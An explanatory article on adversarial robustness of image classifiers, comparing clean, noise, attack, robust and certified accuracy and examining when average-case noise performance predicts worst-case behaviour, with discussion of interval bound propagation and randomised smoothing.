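# Average-case and worst-case robustness to adversarial perturbation, and what interval bound propagation can guarantee

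## Clean, attacked, robust and certified accuracy

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone slightly alters its inputs to make it fail. The field took shape more than a decade ago, when researchers found that neural networks that did very well on ordinary photographs misclassified altered copies that a person could hardly tell from the originals. These copies are called adversarial examples. Developers normally judge a network by an average, such as the share of test images it classifies correctly, but an adversary needs only one alteration that works. Some kinds of average performance help predict how a network will perform against the strongest attack, and others are almost no help.

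AI safety researchers care about the answer because a capable system that behaves well on almost every input could still do irreversible harm on a rare one. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) treats small changes to a known input as a simpler setting for studying guarantees against such failures.

### The classifier and what the adversary may do

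The usual test bed is CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, truck and aeroplane. An image of 32 by 32 pixels has three colour values per pixel, so the network receives a list $x$ of 3,072 numbers, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It returns ten raw scores, the logits, one per class, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. Write $f(x)_c$ for the logit of class $c$ and $y$ for the true class. The margin is

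$$m(x) = f(x)_y - \max_{c \neq y} f(x)_c ,$$

the true class's logit minus the highest of the others. If the picture shows a cat and the logits are 4.1 for cat, 3.3 for dog and less for everything else, the margin is 0.8 and the prediction is right. Had the same picture shown a dog, the margin would be −0.8. An adversary who wants an error has to push the margin down to zero or below.

The perturbation set contains all the altered versions of $x$ that the adversary may use. Its most common form is

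$$B_\epsilon(x) = \{\, x' \in [0,1]^{3072} : |x'_j - x_j| \le \epsilon \ \text{for every } j \,\},$$

the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\epsilon$ (restricted to valid images). Only the largest single change counts in this measure of distance, so the adversary may alter all 3,072 numbers at once, provided none of them moves further than $\epsilon$. The standard radius for CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which gives the adversary eight steps up or down, about 3% of the range.

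*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses this radius for its public leaderboard of robust models, along with 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. It assumes that these radii are small enough for the true label to stay the same throughout the perturbation set, so any other prediction is an error. It also assumes an adversary who knows the network completely. A robustness figure means little without its perturbation set, since a network can appear robust at 2/255 but highly vulnerable at 8/255.

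### Five ways to score a test image

The five accuracies are all averages over the same test images, but they differ in the score that each image $x$ receives. In the formulas, $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

| Accuracy | Score of one image | In words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | $\mathbf{1}[m(x) > 0]$ | The network is right on the unaltered image |
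| Noise | $P_{\delta \sim r}[m(x+\delta) > 0]$ | The chance that the network is right after a random perturbation $\delta$ from a stated distribution $r$ |
| Attack | $\mathbf{1}[m(x) > 0 \text{ and } m(a(x)) > 0]$ | The network is right on the original and on $a(x)$, the worst version in the set that a particular attack found |
| Robust | $\mathbf{1}[m(x') > 0 \text{ for all } x' \in B_\epsilon(x)]$ | The network is right at every point of the perturbation set |
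| Certified | $\mathbf{1}[\underline{m}(x) > 0]$ | A verifier has computed a proven lower bound $\underline{m}(x)$ on the margin over the whole set, and the bound is positive |

An image counts toward the attack score only if the network classifies it correctly both before and after the attack, which is how *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) defines adversarial accuracy. If only the attacked image mattered, the network would get credit when an attack happened to push a misclassified image into the right class.

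The noise score of one image is its probabilistic robustness, and noise accuracy is the average of these scores over the test set. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) instead defines probabilistic robustness as the probability that a prediction stays unchanged, so a consistently wrong prediction would count as robust. Such definitions can produce figures that look odd beside clean accuracy. In a table in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026), one network has a clean accuracy of 87.16% and a probabilistic robustness of 88.88%. The second figure probably isn't a share of all noisy test images, so reading it as noise accuracy would be a mistake.

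Nobody can calculate robust accuracy by enumeration for networks of useful size. A colour value that may move by up to eight whole steps in either direction has as many as 17 possible settings, so 3,072 such values allow up to $17^{3072}$ combinations, a number of about 3,780 digits. Croce and colleagues note that exact calculation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problem grows. In its place, people report either attack accuracy, which comes from searching for a failure, or certified accuracy, which comes from trying to prove that there is none.

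Many papers report attack accuracy as "robust accuracy". *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), for example, first defines robust accuracy over the whole ball and then describes stronger attacks as lowering the "reported robust accuracy". A stronger attack on the same network changes only the estimate, not the network's true robust accuracy.

### Two averages, three readings

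An average over data and an average over perturbations are easy to confuse, because both turn up in the phrase "average-case performance". Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, write out two training goals that make the difference visible. Let $\ell$ be a loss, a number that is large when the prediction is bad, and let $\Delta$ be the set of permitted changes. Training on randomly perturbed inputs minimises

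$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim r}\, \ell(f(x+\delta), y) \Big],$$

while training against an adversary minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\, \sup_{\delta \in \Delta}\, \ell(f(x+\delta), y) \Big].$$

Both formulas average over images and their labels. Inside that average, one formula averages over perturbations and the other takes the worst perturbation (the supremum). Robust accuracy has the second structure, so it is an average over images, counted equally, of the result under each image's worst perturbation. Uesato and colleagues distinguish this from a much harsher standard, the highest loss on any input that the data distribution could produce. A network with 99% robust accuracy fails that standard, because a single image that can be perturbed into an error is enough to fail it.

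Somebody who asks about average-case performance under adversarial perturbation could have any of three quantities in mind.

Average-case robustness most literally means accuracy under random perturbations. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) use the term this way in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, where they average results over 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, fog and several types of noise. The corruptions are not chosen to fool the network. Noise accuracy is the average-case measure for small random changes to pixel values.

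A second reading is accuracy under one particular attack, with a fixed method and number of steps, averaged over test images. Most published robustness figures are of this kind. Uesato and colleagues call the corresponding loss a surrogate and point out that it is biased, because it can be lower than the true worst-case loss but never higher.

Finally, the phrase can mean the true worst case within each perturbation set, averaged over test images. Only this is robust accuracy.

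Robust accuracy lets the adversary choose a different perturbation for each image. Hendrycks and Dietterich write adversarial robustness as $\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b} P(f(x+\delta)=y)$, with the minimum outside the probability over images. Read literally, this formula makes the adversary add the same $\delta$ to every image. Suppose there are two images, and the network can be fooled on either one, but no single perturbation fools it on both. The worst shared perturbation then leaves 50% accuracy, while a separate choice for each image leaves 0%.

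Accuracy under attack can rank networks in the opposite order from accuracy on clean images or random noise. In tests by Robey and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training scored 94.38% on clean images, 91.31% on images with uniform random noise from inside the 8/255 ball (100 draws per image), and 1.25% against projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that follows the network's gradients towards higher loss. A second network, trained on PGD's perturbations, scored 84.38%, 84.15% and 47.07% on the same three tests.

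### The order of the five numbers

The definitions fix an order that holds for every network and every test set:

$$\text{certified} \;\le\; \text{robust} \;\le\; \text{attack} \;\le\; \text{clean}.$$

Each inequality holds for every image's score, so it also holds for the averages. If a sound verifier, one that never declares a false property proved, certifies an image, then the network is right at every point of the perturbation set, and the image counts towards robust accuracy. If an image counts towards robust accuracy, the network is right on both the original image and the version the attack returned, since both lie inside the set, and the image counts towards attack accuracy. An image that counts towards attack accuracy also counts towards clean accuracy by definition.

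If a paper's definition of attack accuracy doesn't require the original image to be classified correctly, attack accuracy can exceed clean accuracy, but robust accuracy still cannot exceed either.

Robust accuracy is at most noise accuracy if the random perturbations always stay inside the perturbation set, because a robust image then survives all of them and scores a full 1. This argument fails if the noise can leave the set. Gaussian noise is unbounded, and Zhang and colleagues use it at scales from 0.1 to 0.2, whereas 8/255 is only about 0.03. If the scale is the standard deviation, roughly three quarters of the colour values move by more than 8/255 even at 0.1. A network could withstand every change of up to 8/255 and still classify such noisy images so poorly that its noise accuracy is lower than its robust accuracy.

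Noise accuracy can be higher or lower than clean accuracy, since random changes sometimes correct a mistake. In Robey and colleagues' tests on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, one network scored 80.69% on clean images and 85.55% under noise.

The same kind of sandwich holds for the losses that people use in training, with the direction reversed because a high loss is bad. As Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, set out, the loss at the point an attack finds under-approximates the worst loss in the ball, and the loss at a verifier's bounds over-approximates it:

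$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} \;\le\; \max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} \mathcal{L}(f(x'), y) \;\le\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{verified}}.$$

### A worked example with 100 images

In a hypothetical test set of 100 images, the network classifies 94 correctly. An attack searches each image's perturbation set and finds an error for 34 of those 94, which leaves 60. A verifier then proves that the network classifies 35 of the 60 correctly over their whole perturbation sets.

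Of the 100 images, 6 were misclassified before any attack, 34 have a known adversarial example, 35 are proven robust, and 25 have neither a proof nor a known adversarial example. Each of those 25 is either robust without a proof or vulnerable to a perturbation that the attack missed, and the figures don't show which. Robust accuracy is therefore between 35% and 60%. A noise accuracy of 93% would not narrow that range, because it only gives an upper bound, and the attack already gives a tighter one of 60%.

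Running more attacks and giving the verifier more time can narrow the gap between the upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy. Suppose a second attack, run on its own, fails on 63 images but succeeds on 5 of the 60 that survived the first. The second attack looks weaker, but it lowers the upper bound to 55%, because a robust image must survive every attack. Averaging the two results to get 61.5% would be an error. If the verifier gets more time and proves another 12 images robust, the lower bound rises to 47%, and only 8 images remain undecided.

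*Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) contrasts attacked accuracy, an upper bound on robust accuracy, with certified accuracy, a lower bound. Attacked accuracy holds only for the fixed set of attacks tried, while certified accuracy holds against any adversary who stays within the norm bound.

Real gaps between floor and ceiling range from almost nothing to nearly the whole of the attack figure. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of training methods that aim at provable robustness, trained the same architecture in several ways on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

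| Training | Clean | Attack | Certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On interval bounds (IBP) | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% |
| On PGD's perturbations | 78.71% | 35.93% | about 0% |

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron by propagating limits through the network, and training on those limits makes the network easier to verify. The robust accuracy of the IBP network is therefore known to within 0.2 percentage points, or about 20 of the 10,000 test images. For the PGD network, it could lie anywhere between about 0 and 35.93%. The lower figure is rough, since Mao and colleagues gave the verifier 1,000 seconds per image and it certified none of the first ten.

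The PGD network is slightly ahead in attack accuracy, but these numbers don't show whether it is ahead in robust accuracy. Mu and Lim warn that rankings by attack accuracy may differ from the true ones. I would not read the certified zero as evidence of fragility, because failing to prove robustness does not show that an adversarial example exists. Croce and colleagues leave certified figures out of their leaderboard on the grounds that these lower bounds often underestimate robustness significantly, especially when training did not involve certification, and that the upper bounds from attacks are usually much tighter.

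Clean accuracy is also an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a very loose one. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that a WideResNet-28-10, a widely used image network, has a clean accuracy of 94.78% on CIFAR-10 and a robust accuracy of 0% at 8/255. Robust accuracy measured with attacks is usually an estimate, but this figure is effectively exact because robust accuracy cannot be lower than zero. Essentially every image that the network classified correctly therefore had an adversarial example.

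## The case that average performance predicts the worst case

Clean accuracy is a poor guide to robust accuracy, but accuracy under heavy random noise is a more plausible predictor because noisy images are a harder test than clean ones. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that adversarial examples and errors on noisy images are the same phenomenon. Both come from the error set, which is the set of all inputs the network misclassifies. Noise accuracy depends on how much of the space around an image the error set fills, while adversarial robustness depends on the distance from the image to the nearest point in the set. If the error set has a simple enough shape, either quantity determines the other.

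Predicting worst-case performance from average performance would be very useful if it worked generally, because anyone can estimate the error rate under noise by drawing samples, whereas finding the nearest error exactly is NP-hard.

### The distance to a flat boundary

The argument uses Euclidean ($\ell_2$) distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so many small changes add up. Suppose $x_0$ is a correctly classified image and the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat and lies at distance $d$ from it. Let $w$ be the unit vector pointing from $x_0$ to the nearest point on the boundary. A perturbation $\delta$ causes an error exactly when it moves the image at least $d$ in that direction, which means $w \cdot \delta \ge d$.

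Now let $\delta$ be Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of the $n$ input values. Its movement along the single direction $w$ is also Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, however large $n$ is. Writing $\Phi(t)$ for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$, the error rate is

$$\mu = P(w \cdot \delta \ge d) = 1 - \Phi(d/\sigma), \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu).$$

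With 1% error at $\sigma = 0.1$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.33 and the nearest error is 0.23 away. This distance doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, but the length of the noise is about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, which is 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 39 for an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values. The nearest error is therefore about 24 times closer than a typical noisy copy for CIFAR-10 and 167 times closer for ImageNet, because nearly all of the noise is in directions that don't affect the answer.

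Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, had already proved that a linear classifier's robustness to random noise exceeds its adversarial robustness by a factor proportional to $\sqrt{n}$. They also give an example of a classifier with perfect clean accuracy and almost no robustness. Each image contains one vertical or one horizontal line, and every pixel is also brighter by a tiny amount $a$ in vertical-line images and darker by $a$ in horizontal-line images. A classifier that adds up the pixels makes no mistakes, but its boundary is only $a\sqrt{n}$ from each image, which is 0.05 for a 5 by 5 image with $a = 0.01$.

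### How well real networks fit the formula

Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues tested whether the formula holds for them. For each test image, they found the noise scale at which the network misclassifies 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. They did this on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with ordinary networks, networks trained on Gaussian noise and one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Most results were close to the flat-boundary prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, and its nearest errors were farther from the test images than predicted.

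I think this is good evidence about typical images and weaker evidence about any single one, because the plots show medians over groups of 50 images and PGD can miss the nearest error. One ImageNet example shows how much a single image can differ from the typical case. At $\sigma = 0.08$, the network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. If the boundary with the poodle class were flat, that rate would put it at a distance of 0.246 from the photograph. An attack targeting the poodle class found an error at 0.189, reasonably close to that, but an attack that could target any wrong class found one at 0.024. A flat boundary at 0.024 would cause 38% of noisy copies to be misclassified, so either the network very often classified noisy copies as that other class (an indri, a kind of lemur) or the boundary there was far from flat.

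The link also gives an easy way to check proposed defences. Ford and colleagues measured several published ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression and random resizing, that other researchers had already broken. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. But a defence that works can also fail this check. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, adversarial training increased robustness to small perturbations, yet accuracy in Gaussian noise at $\sigma = 0.3$ was 78.2%, against 96.9% for the ordinary network. The robust network seems to have learned to threshold its input pixels, which makes its decision boundary very unlike a plane.

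Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, more directly challenge the idea that average-case and worst-case robustness are a single phenomenon. They added a term to the training loss to raise or lower class selectivity, which measures how strongly a neuron responds to one class over the others. Lowering it improved average-case robustness, raising accuracy on corrupted photographs from 13.5% to 17%, but reduced worst-case robustness by making the networks more vulnerable to gradient attacks. Their average-case test covered blur, fog and other corruptions as well as noise, so the result counts against a general link more than against the Gaussian one. Ford and colleagues also found limits to the general link, since their adversarially trained network scored 55% on the most severe contrast corruption of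 CIFAR-10, while the ordinary one scored 86%.

### What holds for noisy images, and not for the original

One part of the argument needs no assumption about the network. Draw noisy copies of $x_0$ at scale $\sigma$, and let $\mu$, below one half, be the share that land in the error set. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality then gives

$$\text{median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error} \;\le\; \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu).$$

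The right-hand side is the flat-boundary distance again. Among all error sets that contain a given share of the noisy copies, a half-space (everything on one side of a plane) is furthest from the rest. Therefore, for any network with 1% error at $\sigma = 0.1$, at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error.

Results of this type need a precisely known distribution. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proved one for a simple synthetic dataset, linking the error rate to the average distance to the nearest misclassified point. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of natural photographs, so Ford and colleagues added noise whose distribution they knew. They ran PGD from 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and found that all five of their networks were close to the limit, which means the networks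 could not have become much more robust on noisy images without making fewer errors in noise.

However, the inequality gives no comparable bound for the original image, which is not a typical noisy copy. Suppose the error set is a shell of all points between 38.96 and 50 away from $x_0$ in the ImageNet space of 150,528 dimensions, ignoring the limits on pixel values. At $\sigma = 0.1$, the length of the noise has a mean of 38.80 and a standard deviation of 0.07, so about 1% of noisy copies land in the shell. The median noisy copy is about 0.16 from the nearest error, as the inequality requires. The original image is 38.96 from the nearest error, 167 times further than the flat-boundary formula predicts.

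A network can also have high noise accuracy and still have an adversarial example nearby, which is the worse failure for anyone who wants reassurance. If the error set is just a ball of radius 0.01 whose centre is 0.02 from $x_0$, noise will practically never hit it. Noise accuracy is then almost 100%, but there is an adversarial example at distance 0.01.

Convexity rules out one failure or the other. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

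- If the error set is convex, all of it lies beyond the plane that touches it at its nearest point. The noise error is then at most that of a half-space at distance $d$, which gives $d \le \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$. Errors in noise imply a nearby adversarial example.
- If the set of correctly classified points is convex, everything beyond the plane at the nearest error is also an error. The inequality turns round to $d \ge \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$, and low noise error implies robustness.

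The small ball is an example of the first case, and the shell is an example of the second. Only the second case would let a good average guarantee a good worst case, and nobody has shown that the correct region around a photograph is convex for an ordinary network.

### How small the noise error would have to be

Even where the flat-boundary formula works, it requires extremely low error rates. The table gives the highest noise error compatible with a flat boundary at each distance.

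| Distance to nearest error | Noise at $\sigma = 0.1$ | Noise at $\sigma = 0.25$ | Noise at $\sigma = 0.6$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | $3 \times 10^{-7}$ | 2.3% | 20% |
| 1 | $8 \times 10^{-24}$ | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 4.8% |
| 2 | $3 \times 10^{-89}$ | $6 \times 10^{-16}$ | 0.04% |
| 5 | about $10^{-545}$ | $3 \times 10^{-89}$ | $4 \times 10^{-17}$ |

Ford and colleagues make the same point about the bottom right-hand cell, which shows that even in noise as heavy as $\sigma = 0.6$, the error rate must be below $10^{-15}$ for the nearest error to be more than 5 away. Sampling could never confirm a rate that low, and trained networks come nowhere near it. Ford and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with noise at $\sigma = 0.15$, and it scored 99.9% on noisy training images and 77.5% on noisy test images.

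The same calculation applies to the standard perturbation set on CIFAR-10. If the direction $w$ is spread evenly over all 3,072 values, an adversary who changes each of them by 8/255 moves the image 1.74 towards the boundary. To be safe, the network would need an error rate below about $10^{-67}$ in noise at $\sigma = 0.1$. Uniform noise drawn from inside the set is even less informative. Its component along $w$ has a standard deviation of only 0.018, so the adversary's move is 96 standard deviations. This makes it much less surprising that the ordinary network tested by Robey and colleagues did well under such noise and badly against PGD.

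Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, start from similar geometry but draw the opposite practical lesson, that random testing is a bad way to find adversarial weakness. They trained networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with a median test accuracy of 95.80%, and could successfully attack 89.96% of the test images. They then gave each vulnerable image 2,000 random perturbations of up to a chosen multiple of the length of its smallest known attack. At twice that length, only 0.17% of the vulnerable images were misclassified even once. The share rose to 2.57% at five times the length and 40.57% at ten times. For ResNet-50, a pretrained ImageNet network, the share was only 2.5% at ten times the length, although attacks succeeded on 94.2% of images.

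They also prove that if a flat boundary lies at distance $d$ and perturbations come uniformly from a ball of radius $r \ge d$, the chance of an error is at most

$$\tfrac12\left(1 - \frac{d^2}{r^2}\right)^{n/2}.$$

For CIFAR-10 with $r = 10d$ this is about $10^{-7}$, so 2,000 draws should expose at most about one vulnerable image in 5,000, far below the observed 40.57%. Either the attack overestimated the distance to the nearest error or the boundaries bend around the images. In both cases, assuming flat boundaries at the measured distances underestimates how often noise causes errors.

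The two papers are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest, because they use noise of very different lengths. If the decision boundary is flat in the CIFAR-10 input space, Gaussian noise 24 times as long as the distance to the nearest adversarial example causes an error 1% of the time, while noise 10 times as long as that distance causes one less than once in 60 million draws. Errors under noise are therefore a sign of nearby adversarial examples, but the absence of errors under mild noise is very weak evidence that there are none.

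Ford and colleagues report that training on noise moderately improves adversarial robustness, but Sutton and colleagues found no significant reduction in vulnerability and a large drop in accuracy.

### Whether attacks represent noise

Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, tests the link in reverse, asking whether a successful attack indicates much about the risk from random perturbations of the same size. For an attack in direction $v$, he draws noise biased towards $v$, rescales it to the attack's size and counts how often the network fails. A parameter $\kappa$ sets the bias, from plain noise at $\kappa = 0$ to samples increasingly close to the attack as $\kappa$ grows. His reference value for $\kappa$ is the fourth root of the input dimension, about 19 for ImageNet. At that value, an image's failure rate still correlates fairly well with its failure rate in plain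 noise.

These are his results for ResNet-50 on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, at a radius of 8/255:

| Attack | Success rate | Average failure rate near noise (reference $\kappa$) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PGD, 20 steps | 100% | 3.1% |
| FGSM, a single gradient step | 90.9% | 14.4% |
| Rossolini's noise-aware attack | 99.5% | 17.8% |

PGD finds an error on every image, but mostly in narrow regions that noise seldom reaches. FGSM is a weaker attack, and the errors it finds are more like those that noise causes. Rossolini also searched with random perturbations, up to 700,000 per image, and found errors on far fewer images than the attacks did, except at large radii.

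None of this refutes Ford and colleagues, since the adversary's direction is also rare when the boundary is flat. But it does mean that neither the attack success rate nor the risk of failure under noise can be used as an estimate of the other. Whether failures that noise almost never causes should count at all is a separate question that depends on what robustness is for.

### Random networks have small adversarial perturbations

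If adversarial examples come from high-dimensional geometry, they should appear even in untrained networks. Recent theorems confirm this for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image. The networks in these theorems have random weights and a single output whose sign is the prediction, so an adversarial example is a nearby input that flips the output's sign.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) uses an isoperimetric inequality for rotations. A random first layer has no preferred direction, so rotating the input is equivalent to drawing a new network. If the output is positive on a fair share of the rotated inputs and negative on a fair share, nearly every input must be close to one whose output has the opposite sign. With $c$ channels at each input position, the perturbation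 needed to flip the sign is at most $\tau/\sqrt{c-2}$ times the input's norm, with probability at least $1 - 2e^{-\tau^2/32}$. This result holds for odd activation functions, and a similar one holds for ReLU at constant depth.

A 95% guarantee needs $\tau$ of about 11, so even for an input with 3,072 channels at a single position, the bound on the perturbation is about 20% of the input's length. For a photograph with three colour channels, the formula guarantees nothing useful. The proof also doesn't show how to find the perturbation.

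Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, improve on both the distance and the method. They prove that, with probability at least 0.95, one gradient step flips the sign of the output, and that for typical inputs the step's length is of the order of the input's length divided by $\sqrt{n}$, which is essentially the shortest possible. The core of the proof is that, with high probability, the output is at most some constant $a$ in size, the gradient is at least $C$, and the gradient changes by no more than $C/3$ within a distance of $2a/C$. The slope therefore stays at least $2C/3$ over that distance, so a step of length $2a/C$ changes the output by at least $4a/3$, enough to flip its sign.

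These random networks are nearly linear over the distance that matters, which is close to what Ford and colleagues assumed for trained ones. The theorem needs constant depth, a smooth activation (which excludes ReLU) and channel counts that don't grow too much between layers. More importantly, "most" refers to random draws of the weights, and training can produce very atypical weights. The trained IBP network of Mao and colleagues, for example, is provably robust on many images.

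### When an average does imply a worst case

The tiny ball of errors next to $x_0$ defeats any noise test because the margin can fall from comfortably positive to negative over a very short distance. A limit on how fast the margin changes removes that possibility. Suppose that it satisfies a Lipschitz condition,

$$|m(x') - m(x'')| \le L \max_j |x'_j - x''_j| ,$$

for some known constant $L$. If the network fails at a point $z$, so that $m(z) \le 0$, the margin is at most $Lr$ everywhere within $r$ of $z$. So lay out a grid that comes within $r$ of every point in the perturbation set. If the margin exceeds $Lr$ at every grid point, no failure exists anywhere in the set.

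The grid is too large to be practical. Each of the $n$ values ranges over an interval of length $2\epsilon$ and needs $\lceil \epsilon/r \rceil$ settings, so the grid has $\lceil \epsilon/r \rceil^n$ points. With $r = \epsilon/2$, each value needs only two settings, but a CIFAR-10 image still needs $2^{3072}$ points, a 925-digit number.

Random sampling has the same problem. The points within $r$ of a failure fill at least a share $(r/2\epsilon)^n$ of the set, and this share is smallest when the failure is at a corner. The network is therefore robust if the share of points with a margin of $Lr$ or less is below $(r/2\epsilon)^n$. This theorem derives a worst-case guarantee from an average, but at $r = \epsilon/2$ it requires a share below about $10^{-1850}$. Daniely and Mehalel use a covering of this kind in their proof, but they first split the problem into low-dimensional pieces because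 the number of points in the covering grows exponentially with dimension.

If the margin at the original image exceeds $L\epsilon$, the whole set is safe, so checking one point is sufficient when $L$ is small enough. The remaining task is to find $L$. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that bounds on a network's global Lipschitz constant tend to be very loose, and that computing the local constant is intractable for general networks. Their method, randomised smoothing, builds a new classifier whose rate of change is known in advance.

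### Randomised smoothing

Start with any classifier $f$, which now returns a class. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ chooses most often when Gaussian noise is added to the input:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\, P\big(f(x+\delta) = c\big), \qquad \delta \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

If $f$ chooses class $A$ with probability at least $p > 1/2$ on noisy copies of $x$, then $g$ returns $A$ at every point within Euclidean distance

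$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

For $p = 0.99$ and $\sigma = 0.25$, this is $0.25 \times 2.33 = 0.58$.

This is the flat-boundary formula again, and it follows from a worst-case argument. Among all base classifiers that choose $A$ with probability $p$ around $x$, the one that chooses $A$ least often around $x + \delta$ has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. Even that classifier chooses $A$ with probability $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. The formula therefore holds for $g$ with no assumption about $f$, although applying it to $f$ itself requires a flat boundary. Cohen and colleagues also prove that $p$ alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. In Lipschitz terms, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance as the input moves, so knowing $p$ at a single point is enough to guarantee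 the radius.

The guarantee does not carry over to $f$. The base classifier may choose the right class on 99% of noisy copies and still have an adversarial example right next to $x$, or even be wrong at $x$ itself. Getting the protection requires deploying $g$, which means running $f$ on many noisy copies for each prediction. Sutton and colleagues criticise smoothing, arguing that random samples hardly ever hit an adversarial example in high dimensions. As I read it, this is a sound objection to using noise to look for weaknesses in $f$, but it does not affect the theorem about $g$, which does not require finding adversarial examples.

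The guarantee is also statistical, because nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy samples to guess the most common class and 100,000 more to put a lower confidence limit on its probability. The procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a false certificate for an image, so 10,000 test images would produce at most ten false certificates on average. If 99,000 of the 100,000 samples agree, the confidence limit is slightly below 0.99 and the radius falls from 0.58 to 0.57. If all of them agree, the radius is only 0.95, because a finite sample cannot show that $p$ equals 1.

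Smoothing worked at a scale that other certified methods of the time could not reach. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 with a classifier whose clean accuracy was 67%. At a radius of 2 they certified 19%. Smoothing needs a base classifier that performs well on noisy images, so they trained it on noisy images.

The certified region is a Euclidean ball, which is a poor match for the standard perturbation set. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes this as a limitation of symmetric Gaussian smoothing and covers later work on other shapes. A Euclidean radius of 0.58 guarantees robustness to a change of $0.58/\sqrt{n}$ in all $n$ values of an image at once. On CIFAR-10 that is about 2.7/255, a third of the usual 8/255. On an ImageNet photograph it is about 0.4/255, which is less than one step in a colour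 value.

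## The case for tolerating rare failures

An adversarial example that random noise almost never hits may not matter to a system that nobody is attacking. Several researchers therefore argue that a classifier should be required to be right on nearly all permitted perturbations rather than on all of them. In 2018, Stefan Webb and colleagues made this measurable by estimating the probability that a random perturbation causes an error. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, calls this perspective more practical than the worst case and connects it to safety assurance, where engineers have to turn evidence about a model into a claim about a whole system.

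Camera noise is not chosen to exploit a network's weak points, so for many systems the failure rate under noise is closer than the worst case to what users will experience. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) add in *PRBench* that many applications only need the risk to stay below an acceptable threshold. Robey and colleagues argue that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, and they attribute much of the loss to a few rare perturbations. Their remedy, tolerating rare failures, has precedents in other fields. In chance-constrained optimisation, for example, an engineer lets a constraint fail with a small stated probability because guaranteeing it in every case would be too expensive.

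### A tolerance for each image

Let $PR(x)$ stand for the probabilistic robustness of an image $x$, usually under noise drawn uniformly from the perturbation set. Noise accuracy averages it over all test images, which can hide where the failures are. Suppose two networks both have a noise accuracy of 99%. One fails on 1% of the perturbations of every image, and the other fails on every perturbation of 1% of the images. Robey and colleagues tell such cases apart with a tolerance level $\rho$:

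$$\text{ProbAcc}(\rho) = \text{the share of test images with } PR(x) \ge 1-\rho .$$

At $\rho = 0.005$, the network that spreads its failures evenly scores 0% and the other scores 99%.

With uniform noise, ProbAcc(0) is practically the same as robust accuracy. A neural network's margin changes continuously, so if it is negative at one point, it is also negative in a small region around that point, which has positive probability. With any tolerance above zero, an input can still count as correct if the total probability of such regions is within the tolerance.

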